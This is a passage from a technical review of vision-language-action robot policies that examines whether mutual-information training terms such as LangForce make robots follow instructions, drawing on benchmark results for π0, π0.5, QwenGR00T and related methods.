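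In behaviour cloning, a PMI reward with a frozen prior only rescales the gradient. If the policy instead samples its own actions, the reward does more than rescale the gradient, but it then depends on how the policy already maps the instruction to actions.

A developer could also recompute the PMI as the policy changes, which would compound small preferences. For example, if the policy gives the bowl a probability of 0.12 when asked for it, against a prior of 0.1, four rounds at w = 2 raise that probability to about 0.75, provided each round starts from the last result and the prior stays fixed. The same four rounds reduce a starting probability of 0.05 almost to zero. Training cannot distinguish the right preference from the wrong one without demonstrations or labels for the new instruction.

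The failure of random blanking is a good reason to keep the vision-only action loss from training the backbone, as LangForce does. But LangForce's two branches share an action head, which still learns to act without an instruction. Training a separate head for the vision-only branch would show whether sharing the head weakens the policy's response to language.

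## Can a policy depend on its instruction and still do the wrong thing?

A robot that fetches the bowl when someone asks for the cup, and the cup when someone asks for the bowl, depends on its instructions as much as an obedient robot does. The two robots also have the same mutual information between instruction and action. This is the basis of an objection to PMI as a training objective:

1. A PMI reward measures how well the instruction and the action predict each other in a given scene.
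2. This measure does not depend on which action goes with which instruction.
3. The right pairing therefore has to come from another part of the loss, which in practice is imitation.
4. Imitation supplies the pairing only for the scenes and instructions in the recordings.

If all four premises hold, a policy can do well on both terms and still do the wrong thing when someone makes a request that nobody demonstrated in that scene.

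### Swapping the cup and the bowl

In the earlier example, where people ask for the cup 90% of the time, the obedient robot's PMI averages 0.325 nats. The swapped robot takes the bowl 90% of the time overall, so its PMI for each request, and therefore its average, is the same as the obedient robot's. In general, exchanging actions one for one changes π(a|v,ℓ) and p(a|v) in the same way and leaves their ratio unchanged.

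This calculation takes p(a|v) from the policy's own behaviour. If a developer instead fits the prior to the demonstrations and then freezes it, the swapped robot can even score higher than the obedient one, because it departs from what people usually do in the scene. The frozen prior gives the bowl a probability of 0.1, so a robot that takes the bowl nine times out of ten scores 2.083 on average, compared with 0.325 for the obedient robot.

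The objection applies when the actions come from the policy. On demonstrated actions, maximising PMI does favour the right pairing of instruction and action, but if the prior is frozen, this amounts to behaviour cloning.

When recordings of an obedient expert are available, imitation loss easily distinguishes policies that obey from policies that don't. With two equally common requests, a policy that obeys 95% of the time has the same mutual information as one that obeys 5% of the time, but the imitation loss is 0.051 for the first and 2.996 for the second.

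### A request outside the recordings

Now suppose that every recording in one kitchen shows someone picking up the cup. A bowl stands on the right of the kitchen table. In all the other kitchens in the dataset, the bowl stands at the back, where this kitchen has a jar. The table compares four policies, and its last column assumes that people in this kitchen start asking for the cup and the bowl equally often.

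| Policy | Asked for the cup | Asked for the bowl | Imitation loss here | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | takes cup | takes bowl | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ignores the instruction | takes cup | takes cup | 0 | 0 |
| Recalls where the bowl usually is | takes cup | takes jar | 0 | 0.693 |
| Signals the instruction | takes cup | wiggles, then takes cup | 0 | 0.693 |

The recordings in this kitchen contain only one instruction, so mutual information computed from them alone is zero for all four policies. A developer could instead give each policy both requests and compute the mutual information between the request and the policy's own actions, which requires no new demonstrations. Even this, the most favourable case for PMI, rules out only the policy that ignores the instruction.

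A separate network trained on the demonstrations to guess the instruction from the movement would reject the swapped robot wherever both tasks were recorded. In this kitchen, however, it might have learned that reaching to the back of the table means "bowl", and it would then reward the robot for taking the jar.

### Do trained agents signal their instructions?

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents with a closely matching bonus. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning and maximised

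E[reward] + β·I(action; goal | state).

The information term is I(a;ℓ|v) with a goal in place of the instruction. In a five-by-five grid, the goal was either the top-left or the top-right square. The agent gained a point for reaching the correct square and lost a point for reaching the wrong one, so the reward determined which actions went with which goal, as imitation does with instructions for a robot policy.

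With a positive β, the agent revealed its goal with its first step, usually by moving left or right before moving up. With a negative β, it went up for as long as it could before turning. Both routes take the same number of steps, so revealing the goal didn't slow the agent down. A second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first, took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid it than when the first agent revealed it.

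Strouse and colleagues also built a game in which hiding the goal required a detour to fetch a master key. Agents with a negative β learned to make the detour in about half of the training runs, so an information term can lead an agent to give up reward. Agents with a positive β took the shortest route. The experiments therefore show agents signalling their goal by choosing among equally good routes, but not giving up reward to signal it.

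No VLA study appears to have reported such movements. LangForce is unlikely to cause them, because its ratio never includes the robot's action. A method that rewards mutual information between instructions and sampled actions would be more likely to, especially where the demonstrations already vary in ways that don't affect the task.

### Following the words to the wrong place

Some real VLAs behave much like the policy that takes the jar. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. One test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself.

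That result alone does not show why the arm goes to the old place, because people always reached there both in this scene and for this object. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, which kept the original scene but asked for a different object. An arm that follows the scene should go to the place of the scene's usual task, while one that follows the words alone should go to where the requested object stood in the demonstrations for that object. The figures are percentages of episodes.

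| Model | Object moved: old place | Object moved: object itself | New request: scene's usual place | New request: requested object's old place | New request: object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

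OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA take the scene shortcut. The three π models mostly take the instruction shortcut, using the instruction to recall a memorised movement or place instead of finding the named object in the image.

The π0 result illustrates the permutation argument almost exactly. In these scenes, π0 reached the right object in all 200 episodes with the usual instruction and never went to the scene's usual place with the new one. One could therefore always infer the request from where the gripper closed, and if both requests were equally common, the mutual information between request and destination would be 0.693 nats, the maximum. For OpenVLA-OFT it would be essentially zero. Yet neither model's gripper ever closed first on the newly requested object.

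LIBERO-Object puts its targets at only two positions, so in some scenes both shortcuts lead to the same object. In earlier tests that only counted how often a robot took the original object, some errors attributed to the scene may therefore have come from the words of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes where the two shortcuts lead to different objects.

### Blocking the instruction's routes to the action

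π0.5 sometimes reaches the moved object, and its attention suggests that it often locates it. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attend to the part of the image where the moved object now stands. In π0.5, this attention averaged 6.4 times the image average. In the four other models they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this knowledge affects how the arm moves. In π0.5, the action tokens can attend to the instruction directly or to image tokens that have attended to it. They blocked each route by masking the attention between the relevant tokens in every layer. The table gives counts out of 200 episodes with moved objects.

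| Blocked route | Reaches moved object | Goes to old place | Completes task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Direct, from instruction to action | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The count of reaches leaves out two tasks in which the moved object stands at another task's usual place, where a memorised movement could find it by luck. The count of completed tasks includes them.)

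So the same instruction guides the arm to the object through the image, but mostly to the object's old location through the direct route. In the original scenes, where nothing has moved, both routes lead to the same spot, and π0.5 therefore still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. This means that training on ordinary data hardly penalises the direct route.

Another experiment controlled the instruction to each of the two routes separately. In a scene where a carton of orange juice had been moved, the image tokens received no instruction, while the action tokens received the instruction for another object. The gripper closed at that object's usual place in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 of 50 when the action tokens also received no instruction.

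Blocking the direct route did not help π0, which went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes. Its image tokens evidently do not single out the named object, so the policy has no better response once the memorised one is removed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is also incomplete in π0.5. The instruction tokens attend to the image before the action tokens attend to them, so even the direct route carries some visual information.

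### Pathway-Separated Guidance

Ordinary guidance amplifies everything that the instruction changes, including a memorised response. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the two routes separately while the robot is running. At each denoising step, their Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) makes three predictions:

- u, the normal prediction
- u₁, the prediction when the main camera's image tokens cannot read the object names
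- u₂, the prediction when the action tokens cannot read the instruction

It then follows

u + a·(u − u₁) − b·(u − u₂),

with a = 5 and b = 1. The difference u − u₁ is the contribution of the route through the image, which PSG amplifies. The difference u − u₂ is the contribution of the direct route, which it removes.

On LIBERO-Object with moved objects, PSG raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the object first rose from 22.0% to 52.6%. The table gives averages over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites of LIBERO-PRO, with standard LIBERO success for comparison. "Ordinary guidance" is Counterfactual Action Guidance with a blank instruction.

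| Policy | Standard LIBERO: success | Moved objects: reach | Moved objects: success | New request: reach | New request: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 62.6 | 31.7 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| π0.5 with ordinary guidance | 87.7 | 61.1 | 29.6 | 47.7 | 32.1 |
| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2 | 76.5 | 44.7 | 50.4 | 34.3 |
| APT | 96.1 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 50.1 | 30.9 |

Ordinary guidance improved performance on new requests but slightly worsened it with moved objects. When a can of alphabet soup was moved, the arm reached it 5 times out of 50 with guidance, down from 21, mostly because the arm went to the can's old place. APT shows the same pattern relative to π0.5, but it is a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its training method. Strengthening the influence of language can therefore reduce the scene shortcut while leaving the instruction shortcut unchanged or making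 it worse.

PSG works only if the policy already connects the name to the object. It did not improve success on the BBQ sauce, whose name did not draw the policy's attention to the right bottle, and when Zhang and colleagues applied it to π0, no episode succeeded. They chose the weights using tasks and starting positions that overlap with the test episodes. On the 280 LIBERO-Object episodes that shared neither, the improvement was smaller, with success rising from 13.9% to 28.2%. All the tests ran in simulation.

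### Instructions that retrieve memorised trajectories

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, watched what fine-tuned policies do when they fail. They ran π0.5 in 381 episodes with a changed instruction or scene and labelled each one by hand:

- In 200 episodes, the robot carried out the original task or something close to it.
- In 59, it carried out another task from its training data.
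- In 5, it combined pieces of familiar tasks.
- In 101, it did what the change required, or nearly so.
- In 16, it made no coherent movement.

The first three groups, which Chen and colleagues call "retrieval-like", make up 69% of the episodes. GR00T N1.7's behavior was retrieval-like in 73% of the same tests. These totals overstate the evidence for an instruction shortcut, because a policy that ignores its instruction would also carry out the original task.

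The clearer evidence comes from LIBERO-Goal, where changing the instruction sometimes made π0.5 switch to the wrong familiar task. It performed a task that was neither the original nor the requested one in 44 of 120 episodes, and in 21 of 30 when Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the instruction at once.

In nine LIBERO-Object episodes, Chen and colleagues put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. π0.5 followed the shifted object every time, even though the instruction named another, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. It used its cameras to carry out the movement, but not to check what it was picking up.

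For 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks, they also replaced the internal features that the action head reads during one task with features from the other. π0.5's arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but π0.5 never completed the other task. The substituted features contain information from that task's starting image as well as its words, so the experiment shows that these features steer the arm but doesn't isolate the effect of language.

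### Why narrow data permit it

Chen and colleagues explain the behaviour through the flow-matching loss, whose best prediction is an average over the demonstrations that fit the inputs. Let k(ℓ) be the familiar task that an instruction calls to mind. If people always performed that task with nearly the same movement, then

E[a₁ − a₀ | aₜ, t, v, ℓ] ≈ E[a₁ − a₀ | aₜ, t, k(ℓ)],

so a policy can fit the recordings by looking up the task, without working out where the object is.

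Behaviour cloning rewards using the image only by I(a;v|ℓ), the information the image adds about the action once the instruction is known. This is the same problem as the scene shortcut, where it rewards using the instruction only by I(a;ℓ|v). An image always helps with timing and fine adjustments, but if the soup is in the same place in every recording, the policy gains almost nothing from looking for it. A PMI term involves only I(a;ℓ|v), so it doesn't strengthen the incentive to look.

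### Equivariant Counterfactual Training

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene so that a different movement is necessary. In simulation, they do this as follows:

1. Mirror or shift the objects in a recorded scene.
2. Transform the path of the gripper in the same way.
3. Replay the new path in the simulator, and keep it only if the robot completes the task.
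4. Put the original and its counterpart in the same training update and add their ordinary imitation losses.

The two scenes must also look different. When Chen and colleagues mirrored LIBERO-Object front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image while the required movement changed. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Left-to-right mirroring avoided the problem.

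The table shows π0.5's success in percent when objects exchange places, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36.3 |
| Added scenes, sampled independently | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56.1 |
| Added scenes, trained in pairs | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 58.9 |

The new scenes account for nearly 20 of the 22.6 points gained. Pairing mattered more on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark whose recordings already include the same instructions in differently arranged scenes. There, pairing existing recordings raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, though each method was trained only once.

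In experiments on a real UR5e arm, every model learned from 400 demonstrations. With objects in unfamiliar positions, the model trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. Training on four layouts raised this to 30 of 40, and pairing the layouts raised it to 35.

ECT helped less when the request itself changed, with average success rising from 21% to 28%. One pair of tests shows why. After ECT, π0.5 completed the original placement in only 3 of 30 episodes when the instruction named a new destination in a LIBERO-Spatial scene, compared with 29 of 30 for the official model. When the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. The combined training data place destinations in varied positions, but every LIBERO-Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so nothing in that suite teaches the robot to check the noun. (The official model also used a different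 fine-tuning recipe, so ECT may not explain the whole difference.)

### What a PMI term can penalise

An exact PMI term can penalise a policy for acting the same way under instructions that call for different actions, if training includes more than one instruction for the scene. But it cannot penalise a policy that consistently responds to each instruction by acting on the wrong object, going to a memorised place, or making a gesture that reveals the request without carrying it out.

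Lian and colleagues can reasonably reply that they present LangForce as a remedy for the scene shortcut alone, and that their loss keeps the imitation term, which ties each instruction to its demonstrated action. A robot that swapped the cup and the bowl would do very badly on that term. In their vegetable experiment, people demonstrated all four targets in the same scene, so imitation supplied every pairing of instruction and action that the test required.

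This answers the objection for demonstrated tasks, but not for a moved object or a new request, where the imitation loss can be just as low for a policy that relies on memory. It also doesn't establish the broader claim that LangForce makes the model learn the "true causal dependency of actions on language instructions". In π0, actions depend causally on the instruction, since changing the words changes where the arm goes, but the arm still goes to the wrong place.

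It is hard to predict how LangForce would behave if objects were moved. In π0.5, correct reaches depend on image tokens that have attended to the instruction. LangForce's image tokens come before the instruction, so causal masking prevents them from attending to it. Its queries must match words to objects some other way, such as through instruction tokens that have attended to the image. Swapping two objects and recording where LangForce's gripper first closes, with QwenGR00T as a control, would show whether LangForce's training favours matching words to objects or memorising locations.

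## Do independent tests show that trained policies follow changed instructions?

In simulation, Lian and colleagues tested LangForce on the standard tasks of three benchmarks. Finding out whether a policy obeys a changed instruction takes a different kind of test, with four features:

- **A fixed scene.** If every trial starts from the same image, the policy cannot work out the task by recognising the scene.
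- **Several feasible instructions.** At least one should have no demonstrations in that scene, because behaviour cloning already teaches a policy to tell demonstrated tasks apart.
- **A separate score for the choice.** The test should record which object the gripper reaches, or which path it takes, whether or not the robot then finishes the task.
- **A matched baseline.** The comparison policy should have the same architecture and training data, so that only the loss differs.

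Ji and colleagues built such a test, RoboTwin-IF, for their own method. Each of its 50 scenes has one starting image and two possible instructions. For each scene, they trained on demonstrations of one instruction, chosen at random, and tested both. Without their extra loss, OpenWAM succeeded in 99.0% of trials with the demonstrated instruction and 7.6% with the other. It reached the right object or destination in only 11.0% of trials with the undemonstrated instruction, so it mostly failed at choosing the target.

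*LangGap* (2026) also keeps the scene fixed. It adds 59 tasks to LIBERO, each starting from the same state as an existing task. Ji and colleagues list a 24.5% success rate for π0.5 on these tasks.

Nobody appears to have published LangForce results on RoboTwin-IF, LangGap, LIBERO-Plus or the LIBERO-CF benchmark of Fang and colleagues. LIBERO-Plus would not answer the question anyway because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it changes things like the lighting, camera angle and wording, but never the task. The policy most similar to LangForce seems to be the one in *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), whose training is also meant to keep control sensitive to language. Its simulated robot-control results come from the same three benchmarks as LangForce's.

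### One outside run on LIBERO-PRO

Xu and colleagues ran LangForce on LIBERO-PRO to compare it with their own method, APT. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the benchmark's tests with changed tasks and with moved objects.

| Policy | Test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | changed task | 48 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| π0.5 | changed task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
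| APT, frozen backbone | changed task | 48 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| APT, trained backbone | changed task | 62 | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| LangForce | moved objects | 11 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| π0.5 | moved objects | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| APT, frozen backbone | moved objects | 44 | 7 | 23 | 6 |
| APT, trained backbone | moved objects | 62 | 24 | 10 | 12 |

LangForce does better than π0.5 when the task changes but worse when objects are moved. Xu and colleagues see this as a trade-off and suggest that LangForce ties actions so closely to language that the policy makes too little use of the visual cues it needs when the layout changes. This explanation would be consistent with the instruction shortcut.

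However, LangForce's advantage on changed tasks depends on the doubtful π0.5 baseline. LangForce averages 23% on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, below the 29.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured for π0.5. The evidence that LangForce is weaker with moved objects is more reliable, because π0.5 scores well above it in both papers.

LangForce and the frozen version of APT have identical changed-task scores in three suites (48, 10 and 11), which might be a coincidence or a copying mistake. π0.5 differs from LangForce in its backbone and pretraining as well as its loss. A run of QwenGR00T, LangForce's own baseline, would show whether the loss causes either difference in their scores, but Xu and colleagues don't include one.

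### LangForce beside its own baseline

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, a KAIST study by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), includes that baseline. They tested public checkpoints of five VLAs on SimplerEnv's four WidowX tasks. They ran each policy three times on the same 96 episodes and allowed 240 control steps per episode, four times the standard limit. LangForce succeeded in 73.6% of episodes and QwenGR00T in 65.3%.

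The 8.3-point gap supports the gain that Lian and colleagues report. It is better evidence than their own comparison because one team tested both policies under the same conditions, and that team's figure for QwenGR00T matches the stronger baseline from *StarVLA*. If the 288 episodes per policy are independent, the gap's standard error is about 3.8 points.

Park and colleagues also ran the policies with the standard limit of 60 steps, to collect failures for another experiment. They counted 84 failures for LangForce and 142 for QwenGR00T, which implies success rates of 70.8% and 50.7%. The extra time helped QwenGR00T much more than LangForce. Part of LangForce's advantage seems to come from finishing sooner or needing fewer attempts, which may have little to do with language.

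The two public checkpoints come from different training runs, so the gap between them could come from something other than the loss. Park and colleagues later trained both models, following each model's original protocol but using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to the backbone and leaves the rest fixed. They trained one pair on the original instructions and another on more detailed ones. All figures below are percentages, and the 60-step rates are calculated from their failure counts.

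| Training | Step limit | QwenGR00T | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoints | 60 | 50.7 | 70.8 |
| Public checkpoints | 240 | 65.3 | 73.6 |
| LoRA, original instructions | 60 | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| LoRA, original instructions | 240 | 57.3 | 53.5 |
| LoRA, detailed instructions | 60 | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| LoRA, detailed instructions | 240 | 47.2 | 50.3 |

With matched training, LangForce's advantage disappears. The four differences range from −3.8 to +3.1 points, each with a standard error of about four points. This is the only outside comparison in which one team trained both methods, but it is not a fair test of the published method because the LoRA policies are much weaker than the public ones, each method was trained only once, and LoRA may limit how much LangForce's ratio term can change the backbone.

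### Corrections after a failure

The KAIST study is mainly about a different kind of instruction. Park and colleagues separate what a robot should do, such as putting the carrot on the plate, from how it should do it, such as grasping the carrot by its green end. They argue that an accurate instruction about how to act adds information about the right action even when the task is known:

I(a; ℓ_how | v, ℓ_what) > 0.

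LangForce is named for increasing this quantity, except that here it is also conditioned on the task instruction. A policy that uses the extra information should succeed more often, or at least no less often.

To test this, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a video and a simulator timeline of each episode that had failed within 60 steps. The model diagnosed the failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, such as to move the gripper further right before closing it. In a manual check of 50 corrections, 44 identified the cause of the failure and all 50 were physically possible.

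They then restarted the episode from the same initial state. First, they retried the original instruction with a different random seed to measure how often a second attempt succeeds by luck. A second run kept the original seed and added the correction to the instruction. A third added an inverted correction, which reverses everything the robot could act on, such as left and right or before and after. If a policy uses the content of the sentence, the correction should help more than its inversion. A later control added a neutral sentence of similar length that told the robot to follow the instruction and succeed.

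| | LangForce | QwenGR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 84 | 142 |
| Recovered by retry | 8 (9.5%) | 32 (22.5%) |
| Recovered with correction | 5 (6.0%) | 12 (8.5%) |
| Recovered with inverted correction | 1 (1.2%) | 10 (7.0%) |
| Recovered with neutral sentence | 12 (14.3%) | 19 (13.4%) |
| p-value, correction against retry | 0.549 | below 0.001 |
| p-value, correction against inversion | 0.219 | 0.815 |

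For QwenGR00T, a correction is clearly worse than a retry and about as good as its inversion. For LangForce, corrections do no better than retries, but the numbers are too small to conclude much more. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which counts only the episodes where one condition succeeded and the other failed. For LangForce, only the correction succeeded in five episodes and only the inversion in one, which gives p = 0.219. Even five against none would have given p = 0.06. LangForce might respond slightly to the content of corrections, but this experiment would probably miss it.

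The retry rates of the two policies are not comparable either. LangForce fails less often, so its remaining failures are probably harder ones.

The corrections themselves seem to disturb the policies. Across all five public models, corrections recovered 10.2% of failures with the original seed and 10.8% with the retry's seed, compared with 20.9% for retries, so the original seed does not explain the poor results. The neutral sentence recovered 19.7%, so the presence of an extra sentence does not explain them either.

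### Instructions during the task

Park and colleagues also had a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, monitor the robot and give it advice every eight control steps. In one mode, the model gave advice only when it detected a failure. LangForce's success rate barely changed in this mode (73.6% to 73.3%), while QwenGR00T's fell from 65.3% to 61.1%.

In the other mode it described the next movement every time. LangForce's score then fell by 16.7 points to 56.9%, and QwenGR00T's fell by 11.8 points to 53.5%. The 4.9-point difference between these drops has a standard error of about four points, so it is weak evidence that LangForce's score falls more.

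The drops show that these policies react to text, since adding a sentence to the instruction would make no difference to a policy that ignored it. LangForce's larger drop could mean that language influences it more than it influences the baseline, though in a way that does not help. Unfamiliar sentences may disrupt the network, and some of the advice was probably wrong.

### Training on how the robot moves

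Task success only indirectly measures whether a policy follows instructions, so Park and colleagues also compared the arm's path under each correction with its path under the inverted correction. If the correction contains "left" and the inverted one contains "right", the gripper should be further left under the original correction. A policy that ignores direction words would pass this test about half the time.

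The public checkpoints passed in 53.5% of 581 episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.8% to 57.4%. LangForce passed in 48.0% of its 75 episodes. Its gripper moved a median of 0.09 cm further in the stated direction, compared with 0.18 cm for QwenGR00T.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. BridgeData V2 has only one sentence for each whole recording, which can identify the task but doesn't let the policy learn how words relate to particular movements. The researchers divided the recordings into segments and used GPT-5.4 mini to write a sentence about the robot's motion in each one, based on existing annotations. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 recordings, with the recorded actions unchanged. They added each sentence to the task instruction and trained all five models with LoRA. The table shows the percentage of the time the arm followed the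 stated direction.

| Model | Public checkpoint | LoRA, original instructions | LoRA, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | 48.0 | 47.4 | 77.7 |
| QwenGR00T | 52.6 | 50.9 | 88.1 |
| All five models | 53.5 | 52.7 | 84.4 |

The new sentences had a large effect on every model, and the extra training alone had none. LangForce's loss function did not add to the benefit. With detailed instructions, LangForce's rate of following directions was 10.4 points below its baseline's, with a standard error of about four points, and was the lowest of the five models.

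Success rates improved less clearly; a robot can move left when told to and still miss the spoon. Constant advice during the task no longer lowered success for LangForce (50.3% to 53.1%) or QwenGR00T (47.2% to 51.0%), but LangForce still recovered from slightly fewer failures with corrections than with retries (11.3% versus 13.4%).

### Tasks that depend on how the robot acts

The SimplerEnv tasks never require the robot to use such advice. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, with three tasks in which only the instruction specifies the correct way to act. Each task has 24 episodes, divided equally between two versions of the instruction:

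- **Path:** approach a carrot from the far or the near side, because a transparent barrier that the cameras cannot see blocks the other side.
- **Grasp:** pick up the carrot by its green or its orange end.
- **Place:** put a spoon on the far or the near half of a towel.

No model reliably followed these instructions. Across the public checkpoints and both sets of LoRA models, the robot got the carrot onto the plate in 52 path episodes, and the gripper passed over the barrier in all of them. On the other two tasks, the models followed the instruction in about half of their successful episodes, as chance would produce. The public LangForce checkpoint used the correct half of the towel in 6 of 14 successes and the correct end of the carrot in 10 of 15. Guessing would do at least that well on the carrot task about 15% of the time.

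Detailed training instructions did not help here, perhaps because the models learned only the kind of language that their training covered. Words for the direction of motion appear in 83.5% of the new sentences, but phrases such as "the green end" appear in only 0.004%, and references to the far or near part of something in 0.24%. The path task is also unusually demanding because nothing in the image supports the instruction.

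These results don't refute LangForce's central claim. Lian and colleagues designed it to make a policy carry out the right task, and a policy could choose perfectly between a carrot and a spoon without having learned what "from the far side" means. The KAIST experiments didn't test the ability to choose between objects, because they never changed which object the instruction requested in the same scene. They also covered only one simulated robot and short tasks. However, the results are evidence against the broader idea that LangForce makes actions depend on whatever the instruction says.

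### Changing the task midway

The remaining evidence comes from tests in which the requested task changes after the robot has started. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* reports simulated tests of π0 and π0.5, but not of LangForce. The main scene has two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet, and the instruction specifies which to put on a plate.

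When the instruction changed at the start, π0 and π0.5 followed the new one in 80 of 80 trials. When it changed 15 control steps later, they followed the new one in 2 of 80, although the gripper would not touch a bowl for at least another 20 steps. When it changed later but still before the grasp, π0.5 usually completed the original task, while π0 stalled about as often as it completed that task.

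The researchers measured how much the new words affected the action with a transmission ratio,

ρ = ⟨Δ, d⟩ / ‖d‖².

Here d is the change in movement that the new task requires, and Δ is the change the policy makes when only the instruction differs. A value of 1 means the policy redirects the arm fully, and 0 means the new instruction has no useful effect. They also measured how strongly the action part of the network attends to the instruction.

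| Control step | π0: transmission ratio | π0.5: transmission ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Attention to the instruction stayed between 0.92 and 1.20 times its starting level over the same period. A test that only checks whether a policy attends to its instruction would therefore miss the failure entirely. (For π0.5 the ratio later recovered to 0.45 at step 60, so the loss is not permanent, but changes at that stage still failed.)

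The effect of language faded just as the images began to reveal the task. At step 10, a simple classifier could identify the task from image features alone with 96% accuracy for π0 and 100% for π0.5. The researchers prove that imitation cannot correct the problem from that point on. A policy that replaces its instruction with the task it infers from the scene and the arm's motion has exactly the same imitation loss as one that reads the instruction, because the inferred task always matches the instruction on ordinary recordings. An exact PMI term on the same recordings could not distinguish the two policies either.

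Results on LIBERO-Goal fit this explanation. When the instruction switched to a different object at step 20, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 changes. But when only the destination changed, it followed every change made up to step 40 and 14 of 16 made at step 60. The robot's actions don't determine the destination until it starts carrying the object there.

Lack of skill explains few of the failures in the two-bowl scene. When a scripted controller returned the arm to its starting pose after the instruction changed, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of 160 trials, compared with 1.2% without the reset. Moving the arm to a position from which the new task normally proceeds raised success to 93.1%, but from there the policy could succeed without using the new instruction. The starting-pose result is better evidence that π0.5 can still use the instruction when the image doesn't determine the task.

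Strengthening the new instruction at run time helped much less. Increasing attention to it gave at most 5.0% success. Guidance that amplifies the difference between the predictions under the new and old instructions reached 11.2%, but nearly all of its successes came when the instruction changed at the earliest of the four times. At the later times, the policy's response was apparently too weak to amplify.

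Different training data worked far better. The researchers generated 596 successful episodes in simulation, most with a mid-task change of instruction, and fine-tuned π0.5 on them using ordinary behaviour cloning, with no information term in the loss. The fine-tuned model followed 87.5% of 160 mid-task changes. These tests used the same two tasks as the new training data, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to requests outside that data.

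## Can behaviour cloning on different data do as well?

When each scene comes with only one task, neither behaviour cloning nor an exact PMI term teaches a policy to use language. Recording a second task in the same scene can fix this without changing the loss. Nobody seems to have fully compared such data with a PMI term on the same model, but there is good evidence that behaviour cloning can teach a policy to follow instructions when the data require it.

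### One scene before and after a second task

In the earlier kitchen counter example, 100 recordings show a robot putting a can in a drawer. They all have the same instruction, so H(ℓ|v) is zero. If an operator also records the robot putting the can on a plate, both tasks start from the same image, so a vision-only policy can at best give each movement a probability equal to its share of the recordings.

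| Recordings of the second task | H(ℓ\|v), in nats | Total loss that reading the instruction can save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.305 | 33.5 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 138.6 |

The first recording of the alternative task adds 5.6 nats to the possible saving, while the hundredth adds only about 0.7, so a few alternative recordings can help a lot. This fits the real-arm experiment by Fang and colleagues, where one or two demonstrations of each alternative task clearly raised π0.5's success.

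Across a large dataset, though, the reduction in loss is small. If there are 39 other scenes, each with 100 recordings of a single task, using language at this counter lowers the average loss by at most 0.034 nats. A policy could also get the full reduction by reading instructions only at this counter. Policies trained on LIBERO seem to do something similar, since they follow instructions in LIBERO-Goal's shared scene but often do the usual task elsewhere.

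### Which recordings help

One experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* suggests that the benefit can extend to pairings of object and camera angle that are missing from the data. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on two tasks with different target objects, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they asked for one object using the other object's camera angle, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task it had been trained on from that angle. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both angles, success rose to 75% and the shortcut behaviour disappeared.

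Before the extra recordings were added, the camera angle identified the task. Afterwards each angle had two tasks, so H(ℓ|v) rose from zero to as much as 0.693 nats. The tested combinations of object and angle still had no demonstrations. The extra recordings also increased the amount of training data, which may explain part of the gain. However, generating artificial images of the original recordings from the other angle raised success to 55% without any new robot movements.

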